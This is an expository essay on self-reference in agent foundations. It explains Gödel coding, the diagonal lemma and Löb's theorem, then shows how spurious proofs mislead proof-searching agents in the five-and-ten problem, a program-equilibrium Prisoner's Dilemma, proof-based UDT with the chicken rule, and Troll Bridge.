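# Diagonalization and Löb's theorem in the puzzles of agent foundations

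## How a sentence can refer to itself, and what Löb's theorem says

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. The usual models of rational choice leave this feature out. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized learning agent, stands outside its environment, sends it actions, receives observations and rewards, and never has to reason about itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents dualistic. An embedded agent is smaller than the world it has to model and is made of the same stuff, and the world may contain copies of it. The paper divides the open problems into decision theory, world-models, delegation to more capable successors, and the alignment of an agent's own subsystems. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tries to prove the failures commonly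 attributed to AIXI as an embedded agent.

An embedded agent's world includes the agent's own reasoning, so some of its conclusions will be about its own conclusions. Logicians have studied this kind of self-reference since the 1930s, and papers in agent foundations often cite a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. LaVictoire (2015) explains why in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, lecture notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The theorem shows the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. The agents in this literature are mostly programs that search for formal proofs about the consequences of their actions. Real agents do not work that way, but LaVictoire argues that such programs are the easiest case to analyse and that many of the phenomena persist under randomness and limited computation.

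### Proofs as numbers

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. It consists of rules for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction. Its sentences are only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel made them express facts about sentences and proofs by giving every string of symbols a code number. Church (2022), in *Provability Logic*, assigns each symbol a number and uses these numbers as the exponents of successive primes, so the first symbol's number is the exponent of 2, the second's is the exponent of 3, and so on. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" the number 2, the string "0=0" gets the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A number has only one prime factorization, so anyone can recover the string from the code. A proof is a finite list of formulas, and it gets a code in the same way.

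A proof can be checked mechanically by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The relation "n codes a proof of the sentence with code m" is therefore computable. For every computable relation between two numbers, there is a formula that PA proves for each pair where the relation holds and whose negation PA proves for every other pair. Putting "there is a number n such that" in front of the formula for proof-checking gives a formula for provability. The notation □p stands for the sentence "there is a number that codes a PA-proof of p".

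The sentence □p is different from the claim that PA proves p, which logicians write PA ⊢ p, though the two are easy to confuse. PA ⊢ p is a claim about PA, made from outside it, that somebody could write down a proof of p in PA. □p is a long statement within arithmetic about the existence of a number with certain properties, and PA may or may not prove it. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, points out that the box notation is slightly misleading, because □p contains the numeral for p's code, not p itself.

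When PA proves p, some number codes the proof, and PA can verify that it does, so PA also proves □p. When PA does not prove p, □p is false, but proving this in PA would mean ruling out infinitely many candidate numbers at once. In fact, if PA is consistent, it never proves ¬□p for any p, which follows from Gödel's second theorem, discussed below.

### Self-application

Self-reference in English uses words like "this" and "I", and arithmetic has no such words. It has a substitute. Take any function f and define a new function g by

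g(x) = f(x(x)).

Here x is itself a function that accepts functions as inputs, so x(x) is x applied to itself. Now apply g to g. Replacing x by g in the definition gives

g(g) = f(g(g)).

So g(g) is a fixed point of f, an input that f returns unchanged. This works for any f, even though its definition doesn't refer to g.

As a recipe for computation this goes nowhere, because a computer that wants the value of g(g) must first find the value of g(g). For some functions there is no value to find: if f swaps true and false, g(g) would have to be its own opposite. The remedy is to give f a description of g(g), such as its text or its code number, in place of its value. Self-printing programs, or quines, work like this. Here is one in Python:

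```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap, marked by %r. The second line fills the gap with a quotation of the template and prints the result, which is the program's own two lines. (\n produces a line break, and %% a single percent sign.) Filling a template with its own quotation is the counterpart of x(x). Church gives an English model of the same device, which goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine. A variant reads: "has no proof when preceded by its own quotation" has no proof when preceded by its own quotation. The sentence describes the result of putting the phrase after its own quotation, and that result is the sentence itself.

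The diagonal lemma carries this over to arithmetic. For any arithmetic formula F(x) expressing a property of numbers, there is a sentence ψ such that PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the numeral of ψ's code. We can build ψ as follows.

1. Let d be the function that takes the code of a formula A(x) to the code of A(⌜A⌝), the sentence that has A's own code in place of x. This is self-application, x(x).
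2. The function d is computable, so PA has a formula D(x, y) for "y = d(x)".
3. Let φ(x) be the formula "for every y, if D(x, y) then F(y)". In words: the self-application of formula number x has property F. This corresponds to g(x) = f(x(x)).
4. Let ψ be the sentence φ(⌜φ⌝), which corresponds to g(g).
5. By its construction, ψ means that the number d(⌜φ⌝) has property F. But d(⌜φ⌝) is the code of φ(⌜φ⌝), which is ψ. PA can carry out this calculation, and so it proves ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

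The sentences ψ and F(⌜ψ⌝) are different strings of symbols. The later arguments use only the fact that PA proves them equivalent. The lemma needs very little arithmetic, and Church's proof works in a system without induction.

The diagonal lemma also has a version for several sentences at once. Given k formulas with k gaps each, there are k sentences, each equivalent to its own formula with the codes of all k sentences in the gaps. Two programs that reason about each other's source code require a construction of this type. Saitou and Noguchi (2026) include this version in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, which gives machine-checked proofs of the diagonal lemma and its main consequences in the proof assistant Lean.

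### What PA can prove about its own proofs

Löb's theorem rests on the diagonal lemma and on three facts about □, the derivability conditions. They hold for all sentences p and q.

- **D1.** If PA ⊢ p, then PA ⊢ □p. Whatever PA proves, it also proves to be provable.
- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(p → q) → (□p → □q). PA proves that if an implication and its first half both have proofs, then so does its second half.
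- **D3.** PA ⊢ □p → □□p. PA proves that if p has a proof, then "p has a proof" has one too.

D1 holds because an actual proof has an actual code, which PA can check. For D2, joining a proof of p to a proof of p → q and adding q as the last line gives a proof of q, and PA can describe this operation on codes. D3 takes the most work because it requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA, which takes about a dozen pages according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*. D1 is a rule about what PA proves, and it does not give the implication p → □p, because a sentence may be true and have no proof.

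### Henkin's question and Löb's answer

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. Applying the diagonal lemma to provability gives such a sentence, H, with PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. At first sight, this equivalence allows H to be either provable and true or unprovable and false.

*The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser 2014) traces the replies to Henkin's question. Georg Kreisel answered in 1953 that whether Henkin's sentence is provable depends on the formula used for provability. One of his examples, in a simpler form that Henkin suggested, uses the formula "x ≠ t, and x is provable", where t names the sentence that results from putting t in place of x. This formula is true of all provable sentences and no others, but the sentence t names entails t ≠ t, so PA refutes it. Henkin objected in a review that a formula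 can be true of exactly the provable sentences without expressing provability, and that the question remained open for the standard formula.

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, settled that case: the sentence is provable. The proof covers every formula for provability that satisfies the derivability conditions, and Kreisel's contrived formula violates D2. Löb had first applied the method only to Henkin's sentence. The general theorem was the suggestion of an anonymous referee, who, as Henkin later confirmed to Visser, was Henkin. It reads:

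**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □p → p, then PA ⊢ p.

Henkin's question is a special case, because H ↔ □H contains the implication □H → H.

To prove the theorem, suppose that PA proves □p → p. Applying the diagonal lemma to the property "if x is provable, then p" gives a sentence S equivalent to □S → p. PA then proves each of the following lines.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → p) | diagonal lemma |
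| 2 | S → (□S → p) | from 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → p)) | from 2 by D1 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → p) | from 3 by D2 |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □p) | from 4 by D2 |
| 6 | □S → □□S | D3 |
| 7 | □S → □p | from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □p → p | the assumption |
| 9 | □S → p | from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | from 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □S | from 10 by D1 |
| 12 | p | from 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any p, and the assumption is first used at line 8. The key step is line 10, which derives S. Line 9 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1, so a proof of line 9 yields a proof of S. Once S has a proof, PA can prove □S, which is the condition in line 9.

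At the same referee's suggestion, Löb added that the method of the proof also produces a paradox in ordinary language. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A is any sentence. Suppose B is true. Then what B states holds, so if B is true, A is true. Since we supposed that B is true, A is true. This shows that if B is true then A is true, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true. Logicians call this Curry's paradox. Since A can be any sentence, the same argument would prove that Santa Claus exists. The paradox arises because everyone grants the step from "p is true" to p. If we replace truth with provability, the step from □p to p needs its own justification, and Löb's theorem takes it as a hypothesis.

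PA can prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form of the sentence T, which is □(□p → p) → □p. Given □T and □(□p → p), condition D3 yields □□(□p → p), and D2 together with □T then yields □□p. Applying D2 to □(□p → p) and □□p gives □p. So PA proves □T → T, and by Löb's theorem it proves T. Demski and Garrabrant state the theorem in this form. It is also the characteristic axiom of GL, the modal logic that treats □ as a basic operator. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures every general law of provability in PA, so one can use GL to answer questions about self-referential sentences without handling code numbers.

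### Gödel's second theorem

Let ⊥ be a contradiction such as 0 ≠ 0. The sentence ¬□⊥ then expresses the consistency of PA. In propositional logic, "not A" is equivalent to "if A, then ⊥", so ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem with ⊥ for p. If PA proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove ⊥. So PA, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In LaVictoire's numerical example of the equivalence, "2 + 2 = 5 has no proof" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5".

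The theorem also explains why PA never proves that any particular sentence is unprovable. A contradiction implies everything, so PA proves □⊥ → □p for every p. If PA proved ¬□p for even one p, it would therefore also prove ¬□⊥, which the theorem rules out.

All of this depends on the derivability conditions. J. Barkley Rosser devised a formula under which p counts as provable when some proof of p has no smaller-numbered proof of ¬p before it. If PA is consistent, this formula is true of exactly the same sentences as □. Yet PA proves the consistency statement built from Rosser's formula, as Saitou and Noguchi confirm in Lean. This is because 0 = 0 has a proof with some definite code, and PA proves that none of the finitely many smaller numbers codes a proof of 0 ≠ 0, so 0 ≠ 0 cannot meet Rosser's condition. Whether Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply therefore depends on how a system represents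 its own proofs, not just on which sentences are provable.

### The Henkin, Gödel and liar sentences

Henkin's sentence H means roughly "I am provable", and PA proves it. Gödel's sentence G means roughly "I am not provable". The diagonal lemma gives PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose PA proved G. By D1 it would prove □G, and by the equivalence it would prove ¬□G, so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and since this is what G expresses, G is true. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, it does not refute G either.

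Both sentences are equivalent to sentences that contain no self-reference. Any sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own provability is equivalent to 0 = 0, and any sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own unprovability is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Halbach and Visser stress that the stability of the first result is unusual. If we replace provability with truth for a restricted class of sentences, the answer to the corresponding question ("I am true") depends on the coding and on how the sentence is constructed.

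The liar is the sentence "I am not true". Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(x) that held of exactly the codes of true sentences. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬True(x), would produce a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝). L would then be true if and only if it was not true, which is a contradiction, so no such formula exists. This is Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Gödel's sentence doesn't lead to the same contradiction, because a sentence can be both true and unprovable.

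Löb's theorem gives another proof of Tarski's result. Suppose PA proved True(⌜p⌝) ↔ p for every sentence p. The formula True would then satisfy D1, D2 and D3, and PA would prove True(⌜p⌝) → p, the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, for every p. By the theorem, PA would prove every sentence, including false ones. Tarski's result rules out only a single truth formula for all sentences. For any fixed level of complexity, arithmetic does have a truth formula that covers the sentences up to that level.

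### Why □p → p is not available for every p

Every instance of □p → p is a true sentence of arithmetic, because PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. By Löb's theorem, however, PA proves □p → p only when it also proves p, in which case the implication is trivial. If PA proved "if C is provable, then C" for an unsettled conjecture C, it would therefore also prove C. Gödel had observed in 1933 that a consistent formal system such as PA cannot prove the implication when p is a contradiction. Löb's theorem extends this result to every p that the system does not prove.

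The informal argument relies on the soundness of PA, the claim that every sentence PA proves is true. By Tarski's theorem, PA has no formula that states this claim. PA can state each instance, □p → p, but it cannot prove them all. The sentence □p means that some number codes a proof of p, and PA's axioms do not exclude structures that contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. For example, PA with □⊥ added as an axiom is consistent, because PA does not prove ¬□⊥. But this theory proves that PA is inconsistent, meaning that some number codes a proof of ⊥, even though no ordinary number does.

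One can add every instance of □p → p to PA as an axiom, and if PA is sound, the stronger system is sound too. But the box in the new axioms still refers to proofs in PA, so they don't give the stronger system every instance for its own provability. By Löb's theorem, a system that had all those instances would prove every sentence. Church calls theories of arithmetic "maximally modest" for this reason. The Löbian obstacle, an agent's inability to prove that a successor with the same proof system will act safely, comes from the same limitation.

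Löb's theorem can also work in an agent's favour. Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs and outputs 1 as soon as it finds a proof that it will output 1. Let p be the sentence "this program outputs 1". If p has a proof, the search will reach it and the program will output 1. PA can verify this reasoning from the source code, so PA proves □p → p, this time without having proved p first. By Löb's theorem PA proves p, so the search succeeds and the program outputs 1. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length to statements it calls "potentially self-fulfilling", such as the statement that a certain program will cooperate with a copy of itself. FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it, relies on the same effect.

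## The agent that proves the better option is worse

The self-fulfilling proofs that Löb's theorem supplies to such programs need not lead to a good choice. The five-and-ten problem is the standard example of a bad one. An agent A can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. It knows its own source code and the source code of its world, a program U that returns the agent's payoff. Demski and Garrabrant give the two programs in roughly this form:

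```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)",
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

Each program can refer to the other's code using the same technique that lets a quine print itself. The agent searches for a proof that taking $5 leads to more money, then takes $5 if it finds one and $10 otherwise. This rule looks sensible, and since U pays out exactly what the agent takes, one would expect the search to find no such proof.

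If the search is long enough, it does find one. Let s be the sentence "if A takes 5, the payoff is 5, and if A takes 10, the payoff is 0". PA can carry out the following reasoning.

1. Suppose s has a proof.
2. The agent's search finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes $5.
3. U then pays 5, so the first half of s is true.
4. The agent does not take $10, so the second half of s, "if A takes 10, the payoff is 0", has a false antecedent. In classical logic such a conditional is true whatever its consequent is. Logicians call it vacuously true.
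5. Both halves of s are true, so s is true.

This shows that PA proves □s → s. By Löb's theorem, PA proves s, so the agent finds a proof of s and takes $5.

The sentence s that PA proves is true, because the agent does not take the $10. The mistake is to treat "if A takes 10, the payoff is 0" as information about what the $10 bill is worth. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious, and they use "spurious counterfactual" for any misleading claim about an action that holds only because the agent does not take that action. The error also persists, because further thought leads to the same proof and the agent never gets the experience of taking the $10 that would correct it.

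People do not seem to have this problem. Someone certain to take the $10 might have absurd expectations about taking the $5, such as "I'd have to be blind". These expectations do no harm because they concern the worse option, whereas the formal agent's concern the better one.

### What the result assumes

The agent above is lopsided, as Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge. It takes $5 in response to a proof and $10 by default, so any proof that affects its choice makes it take $5. A more natural agent would look for a provable payoff for each action and take the action with the higher payoff. Whether that agent goes wrong depends on which proofs it finds first, since PA also proves "if A takes 10, the payoff is 10".

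*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works through the argument for this second agent. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes $5. Then PA proves that it does not take $10, and so proves "if A takes 10, the payoff is 0". If the agent finds this proof before the honest one, it takes $5. So if PA proves that the agent takes $5, the agent takes $5, and Löb's theorem completes the argument. The weak point is the step from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds that proof first", which PA can justify only if it can prove enough about the order of the search. This step cannot be valid for every agent, because the same argument with the two bills exchanged would then prove that the agent takes $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

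Löb's theorem therefore does not make every agent that searches for proofs fail. An agent that tries short proofs first takes the $10 in the original problem, since both honest conditionals follow from a few lines of U's code. However, if we replace U with a program that provably does the same thing but is harder to predict, the honest proofs become longer while the spurious one stays about the same length. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the shortest proof can then be the spurious one.

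The argument also assumes that the agent will act on any valid proof of the right form. Checking proofs more carefully doesn't help, because the spurious proof is valid. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a 2012 post that credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works out the problem itself. A malicious proof searcher can mislead this agent with a valid proof.

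### The same equation in a game between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the version for programs, each program can read the other's source code before choosing. The program DIMCID(k), short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", searches for a proof of at most k symbols that if it cooperates, its opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

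This looks like a precaution against exploitation. However, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves that, against any given opponent, DIMCID(k) defects for all sufficiently large k. This includes CooperateBot, which always cooperates. The first published account of DIMCID, in 2022, made the natural mistake of saying that DIMCID would not find the proof it searches for against CooperateBot and would therefore cooperate.

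Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". The sentence DIMCID tries to prove is "if not p, then q", which is logically equivalent to "p or q". Since DIMCID defects exactly when it finds a proof,

p ↔ □ₖ(p or q).

"p or q" follows from p in one step. So if p has a proof, DIMCID finds a proof of "p or q" and defects, which makes p true. This implication, from p having a proof to p being true, is the hypothesis of the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and the theorem's conclusion is p. The argument doesn't depend on q, so DIMCID defects whatever the opponent does.

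The five-and-ten agent satisfies the same equation, apart from the limit on proof length.

| | DIMCID | Five-and-ten agent |
|---|---|---|
| p | DIMCID defects | the agent takes $5 |
| q | the opponent defects | the payoff is 0 |
| "if not p, then q" | if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects | if the agent takes $10, the payoff is 0 |
| default without a proof | cooperate | take $10 |

The match is exact. The first half of s, "if A takes 5, the payoff is 5", follows from U's code alone, so s has a proof whenever its second half, "p or q", has one. The agent would also take $5 if it proved that $5 yields 10 while $10 yields 5 or 0. These sentences contradict U's code whichever bill the agent takes, so they are provable only if PA is inconsistent, in which case s is provable too.

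U never pays 0, so PA refutes q, and "p or q" reduces to p. The equation becomes p ↔ □p, so "the agent takes $5" is a Henkin sentence, and PA proves it. The same holds for "DIMCID defects" when the opponent is CooperateBot. DIMCID's test is only a conditional, which DIMCID makes true by defecting. People expect DIMCID to cooperate because they read the test as a question about what the opponent would do if DIMCID cooperated.

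Defecting is the better choice against CooperateBot in this game, but DIMCID also defects against programs that would reciprocate cooperation. DupocBot(k) cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates. No such proof about DIMCID exists, so both programs defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* settles the outcome of this match, which the 2022 account left open.

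### Proof-based updateless decision theory and the chicken rule

The five-and-ten agent could avoid its mistake by reading the value of each bill off U's code. Researchers still study agents that reason from "A() = 10" because a world may contain other copies of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, each program evaluates an action by what it physically causes, so it treats the other program's choice as fixed. If the other program cooperates with probability x, cooperating yields 2x on average and defecting yields 2x + 1, so both programs defect and each gets 1.

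Identical programs cannot act differently, however, so if this program cooperates, both do, and the payoff is 2. In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent considers what follows if its algorithm has a certain output, wherever in the world that algorithm runs. In proof-based UDT, the agent does this by searching for proofs of sentences of the form "A() = a → U() = u", where a is an action and u a payoff. Nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are, because a proof about U will take them into account. But the agent has to reason about its own output, which makes spurious proofs possible.

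*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) protects such an agent with a rule that Vladimir Nesov had devised.

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that PA proves to follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

The first step is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", under which the agent takes the $10 if PA proves that it does not. Taking the $10 would make the proved statement false, so since PA is sound, no such proof exists. PA also cannot prove "if A takes 10, the payoff is 0", because this sentence and the true one, "if A takes 10, the payoff is 10", together imply that the agent does not take the $10. The agent therefore finds proofs of only the true payoffs and takes the $10 without using the chicken rule.

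Slepnev applies the agent to Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000, and a second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box. U contains two calls to A, one for the prediction and one for the choice. PA can prove from U's code that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. PA proves no other payoffs, by the argument just given, so the agent takes one box.

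An algorithm can contain any rule for responding to a prediction of its own output, including a rule to do the opposite. Nesov made this point in the discussion under *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) to address the worry that a program can't coherently do the opposite of what it has proved it will do. An algorithm with the rule to do the opposite never receives a correct prediction of its output. The rule affects the outcome by ruling out the situation in which the agent would apply it.

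The chicken rule has several drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that it is unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities, because an agent has to divide by zero to calculate the expected payoff of an action it is certain not to take. The obvious remedy is for the agent to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

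In the same discussion, Scott Garrabrant described another weakness of the chicken rule, which assumes that the agent recognises everything that follows from what it has proved. A theorem prover that misses some of these consequences might prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take 5", and could use the longer sentence to complete the Löbian argument. It is also not enough for an agent to ignore proofs about its own action. In Garrabrant's example, the agent has a twin with the same source code, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent can then prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes $5, which leads to the same bad result.

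### Other remedies and their costs

Slepnev mentions an earlier version of the agent that searched for proofs only up to a fixed length. U doesn't determine what that limit should be. Without a limit, the agent might stop at a spurious proof before it reaches the genuine one. Slepnev solves this by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence. The agent's choice then no longer depends on which of two proofs comes first. No computer can implement such an oracle, though Soares and Fallenstein think this is forgivable in a definition of the best action, as opposed to a practical algorithm.

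An oracle does not by itself remove spurious proofs, because the agent still has to ask its questions in some order. Benson-Tilsen studies an agent that checks the possible payoffs of each action in turn and records the first one that PA proves the action yields. Suppose its first question about the $5 bill is whether taking it yields 5, and its first question about the $10 bill is whether taking it yields 0. The answer for the $5 bill is yes, so the agent takes $5 exactly when PA proves that taking $10 yields 0. This is the equation p ↔ □(p or q) again, and the agent takes $5.

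The agent does better if it checks whether any action provably yields the best possible payoff before it considers lower payoffs. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, PA would also prove, vacuously, that this action yields the best payoff. The agent would then choose an action that provably yields the best payoff, and since PA is sound, it would get that payoff. If PA does not prove that the agent avoids any particular action, then it proves none of the conditionals vacuously. The agent does well in both cases. Benson-Tilsen shows that for agents of this kind, no other order guarantees the best result when one knows only the available actions and the possible payoffs. Benson-Tilsen regards this order as a form of the chicken rule and concludes that there is "some small evidence" that logically omniscient agents must limit their self-knowledge.

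Soares and Fallenstein identify two limits of searching for the best outcome first. The method finds a good action only if PA can prove what the action leads to. PA may be unable to prove this if the world includes chance events or other agents searching for proofs about what this agent will do. The guarantee also covers only an agent that reasons about itself. Suppose we use the method to advise a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1. PA proves that the program does not output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3. If the method checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

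Another approach is to evaluate modified copies of the agent. To find out what taking $10 leads to, we replace A in the world program with a simple program that always takes $10, and calculate the payoff. The substitute does take $10, so the antecedent is true and the conditional doesn't hold vacuously. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives correct answers whenever the payoff depends only on the agent's action. But proof-based UDT was meant to let the agent discover its copies by logical deduction, and this method needs someone to locate them first. If we replace only one of the two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other one's action stays fixed, and the method recommends defecting, as causal decision theory does. A commenter on Slepnev's post points out that anyone who could find every instance of the agent in the world would already have solved the problem.

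Another option is to add uncertainty, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that this alone does not guarantee reasonable expectations. An agent might think that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, expect a damaged agent to do badly, and so always turn left. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally at random, known as epsilon-exploration, provides real data, but only about what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. For example, an employer who can read an applicant's source code may overlook a rare, random theft but would refuse to hire an applicant who steals as a matter of policy. An applicant who explores would learn that stealing is profitable. Garrabrant adds that an agent that explores will eventually try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

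### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule blocks proofs that rely on the agent's not taking an action. Troll Bridge is a decision problem in which Löb's theorem misleads the agent without any such proof. In his post *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. Under the bridge is a troll who destroys it if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the logical version, this means that the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

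- +10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent,
- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent,
- 0 if the agent does not cross.

The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It can prove that staying off the bridge yields 0, so it crosses if and only if PA proves that crossing yields +10. Let b be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". We can carry out the following argument in PA.

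1. Suppose b has a proof, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Since the agent crosses, PA proves that crossing yields +10. By the first supposition, PA also proves that crossing yields −10. So PA proves that the agent does not cross.
3. PA also proves that the agent crosses. It can check the proof that led the agent to cross and work out from the agent's code what happens next.
4. PA therefore proves a contradiction. The troll destroys the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
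5. So if b has a proof, then crossing yields −10, which is what b states.

PA proves □b → b, so by Löb's theorem it proves b. The agent becomes certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses. If PA also proved that crossing yields +10, PA would be inconsistent, by steps 2 and 3. Assuming PA is consistent, no such proof exists, so the agent does not cross. Since PA is in fact consistent, the troll would not have blown up the bridge if the agent had crossed.

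PA proves that if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent. Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that crossing yields +10, so the agent crosses. "The agent does not cross" is therefore equivalent to "PA is consistent", which is true but, by Gödel's second theorem, not provable in PA.

The chicken rule does not help here, because it applies when PA proves that the agent will not take an action, and PA never proves that the agent will not cross. The misleading conditional in the five-and-ten problem is true because its antecedent is false, whereas in Troll Bridge, PA assumes that the agent crosses and derives the explosion from that. Writing the chicken rule into the agent's code does not block this derivation, because if the agent crossed under that rule, PA would have proved that it does not cross, and PA would again be inconsistent.

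A version with probabilities makes the agent's behaviour look worse. Here the agent is certain of whatever is provable. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, and if it assigns probability 0 to not crossing, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and it stays if there is a tie. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing. Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10 and the agent crosses. It expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it must have crossed under the zero-probability rule, and the troll destroys the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing yields −10.

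This argument does not depend on the size of the penalty. If the penalty were 0.000001 instead of 10, the agent would still give up a gain of 10, however unlikely it had thought the bad outcome before it found the proof. Random exploration does not solve the problem if the troll also counts exploration as a dumb reason to cross. Demski reports that even an agent using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, can cross safely many times and then stop when it discovers the proof.

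An agent that learns by trial and error, without logical reasoning, is not trapped in this way. The troll can punish its random crossings, and the agent may then never learn to cross. But if the agent starts out expecting a high enough reward from crossing, it crosses and keeps crossing.

### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

Demski objects to the proof-based agent's reasoning but not to its decision. The agent acts only on proofs and cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, so it has no proof that the bridge is safe. But it is certain that the bridge would blow up, when it should be unsure. It also reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by walking across a bridge. The agent with probabilities cannot justify its decision the same way, since it ought to be able to weigh a small risk against a large gain.

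One commenter on the post found the reasoning sane, arguing that an agent that requires proof would cross only if it had proved that crossing is good. That would require proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so the agent should expect the worst if it crosses. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out what a move leads to before calling it foolish. A player who assumes that only a fool would make the move, and that a fool would play the rest of the game badly, will reject the move without finding anything wrong with it.

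Some defenders of proof-based decision theory accept the agent's apparent control over PA and call the problem unfair. Demski agrees that this control is the main issue, since the example counts against the theory almost entirely to the extent that such control is unreasonable. An outside observer who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross would be right to infer that PA is inconsistent. It is much less clear that the agent should use the same inference to decide whether to cross.

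Demski compares this with a standard objection to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action as if the agent had observed itself taking it. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Critics say that an agent following the theory would choose not to smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Likewise, in Troll Bridge, crossing is evidence of inconsistency but does not cause it.

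Another reply is that the result depends on what the agent does by default or in a tie. Demski answers that the troll's rule can be adjusted to match, and that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail. Another proposal is that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. But the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other conclusions are still unreliable. It would also need a sound way to decide when to stop, and it could not base that decision on the harmful proof without having already found it.

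### Is material implication the wrong conditional?

All these agents evaluate actions with material implication, under which "If A takes 10, the payoff is 0" is true whenever A does not take 10. In ordinary use, "if I took the $10, I would get nothing" is a claim about how the payoff depends on the choice, and it is false in the five-and-ten problem. According to this objection, the designer chose the wrong conditional, and Löb's theorem only exposes that mistake. Benson-Tilsen and Demski both accept that implication and counterfactual dependence can differ.

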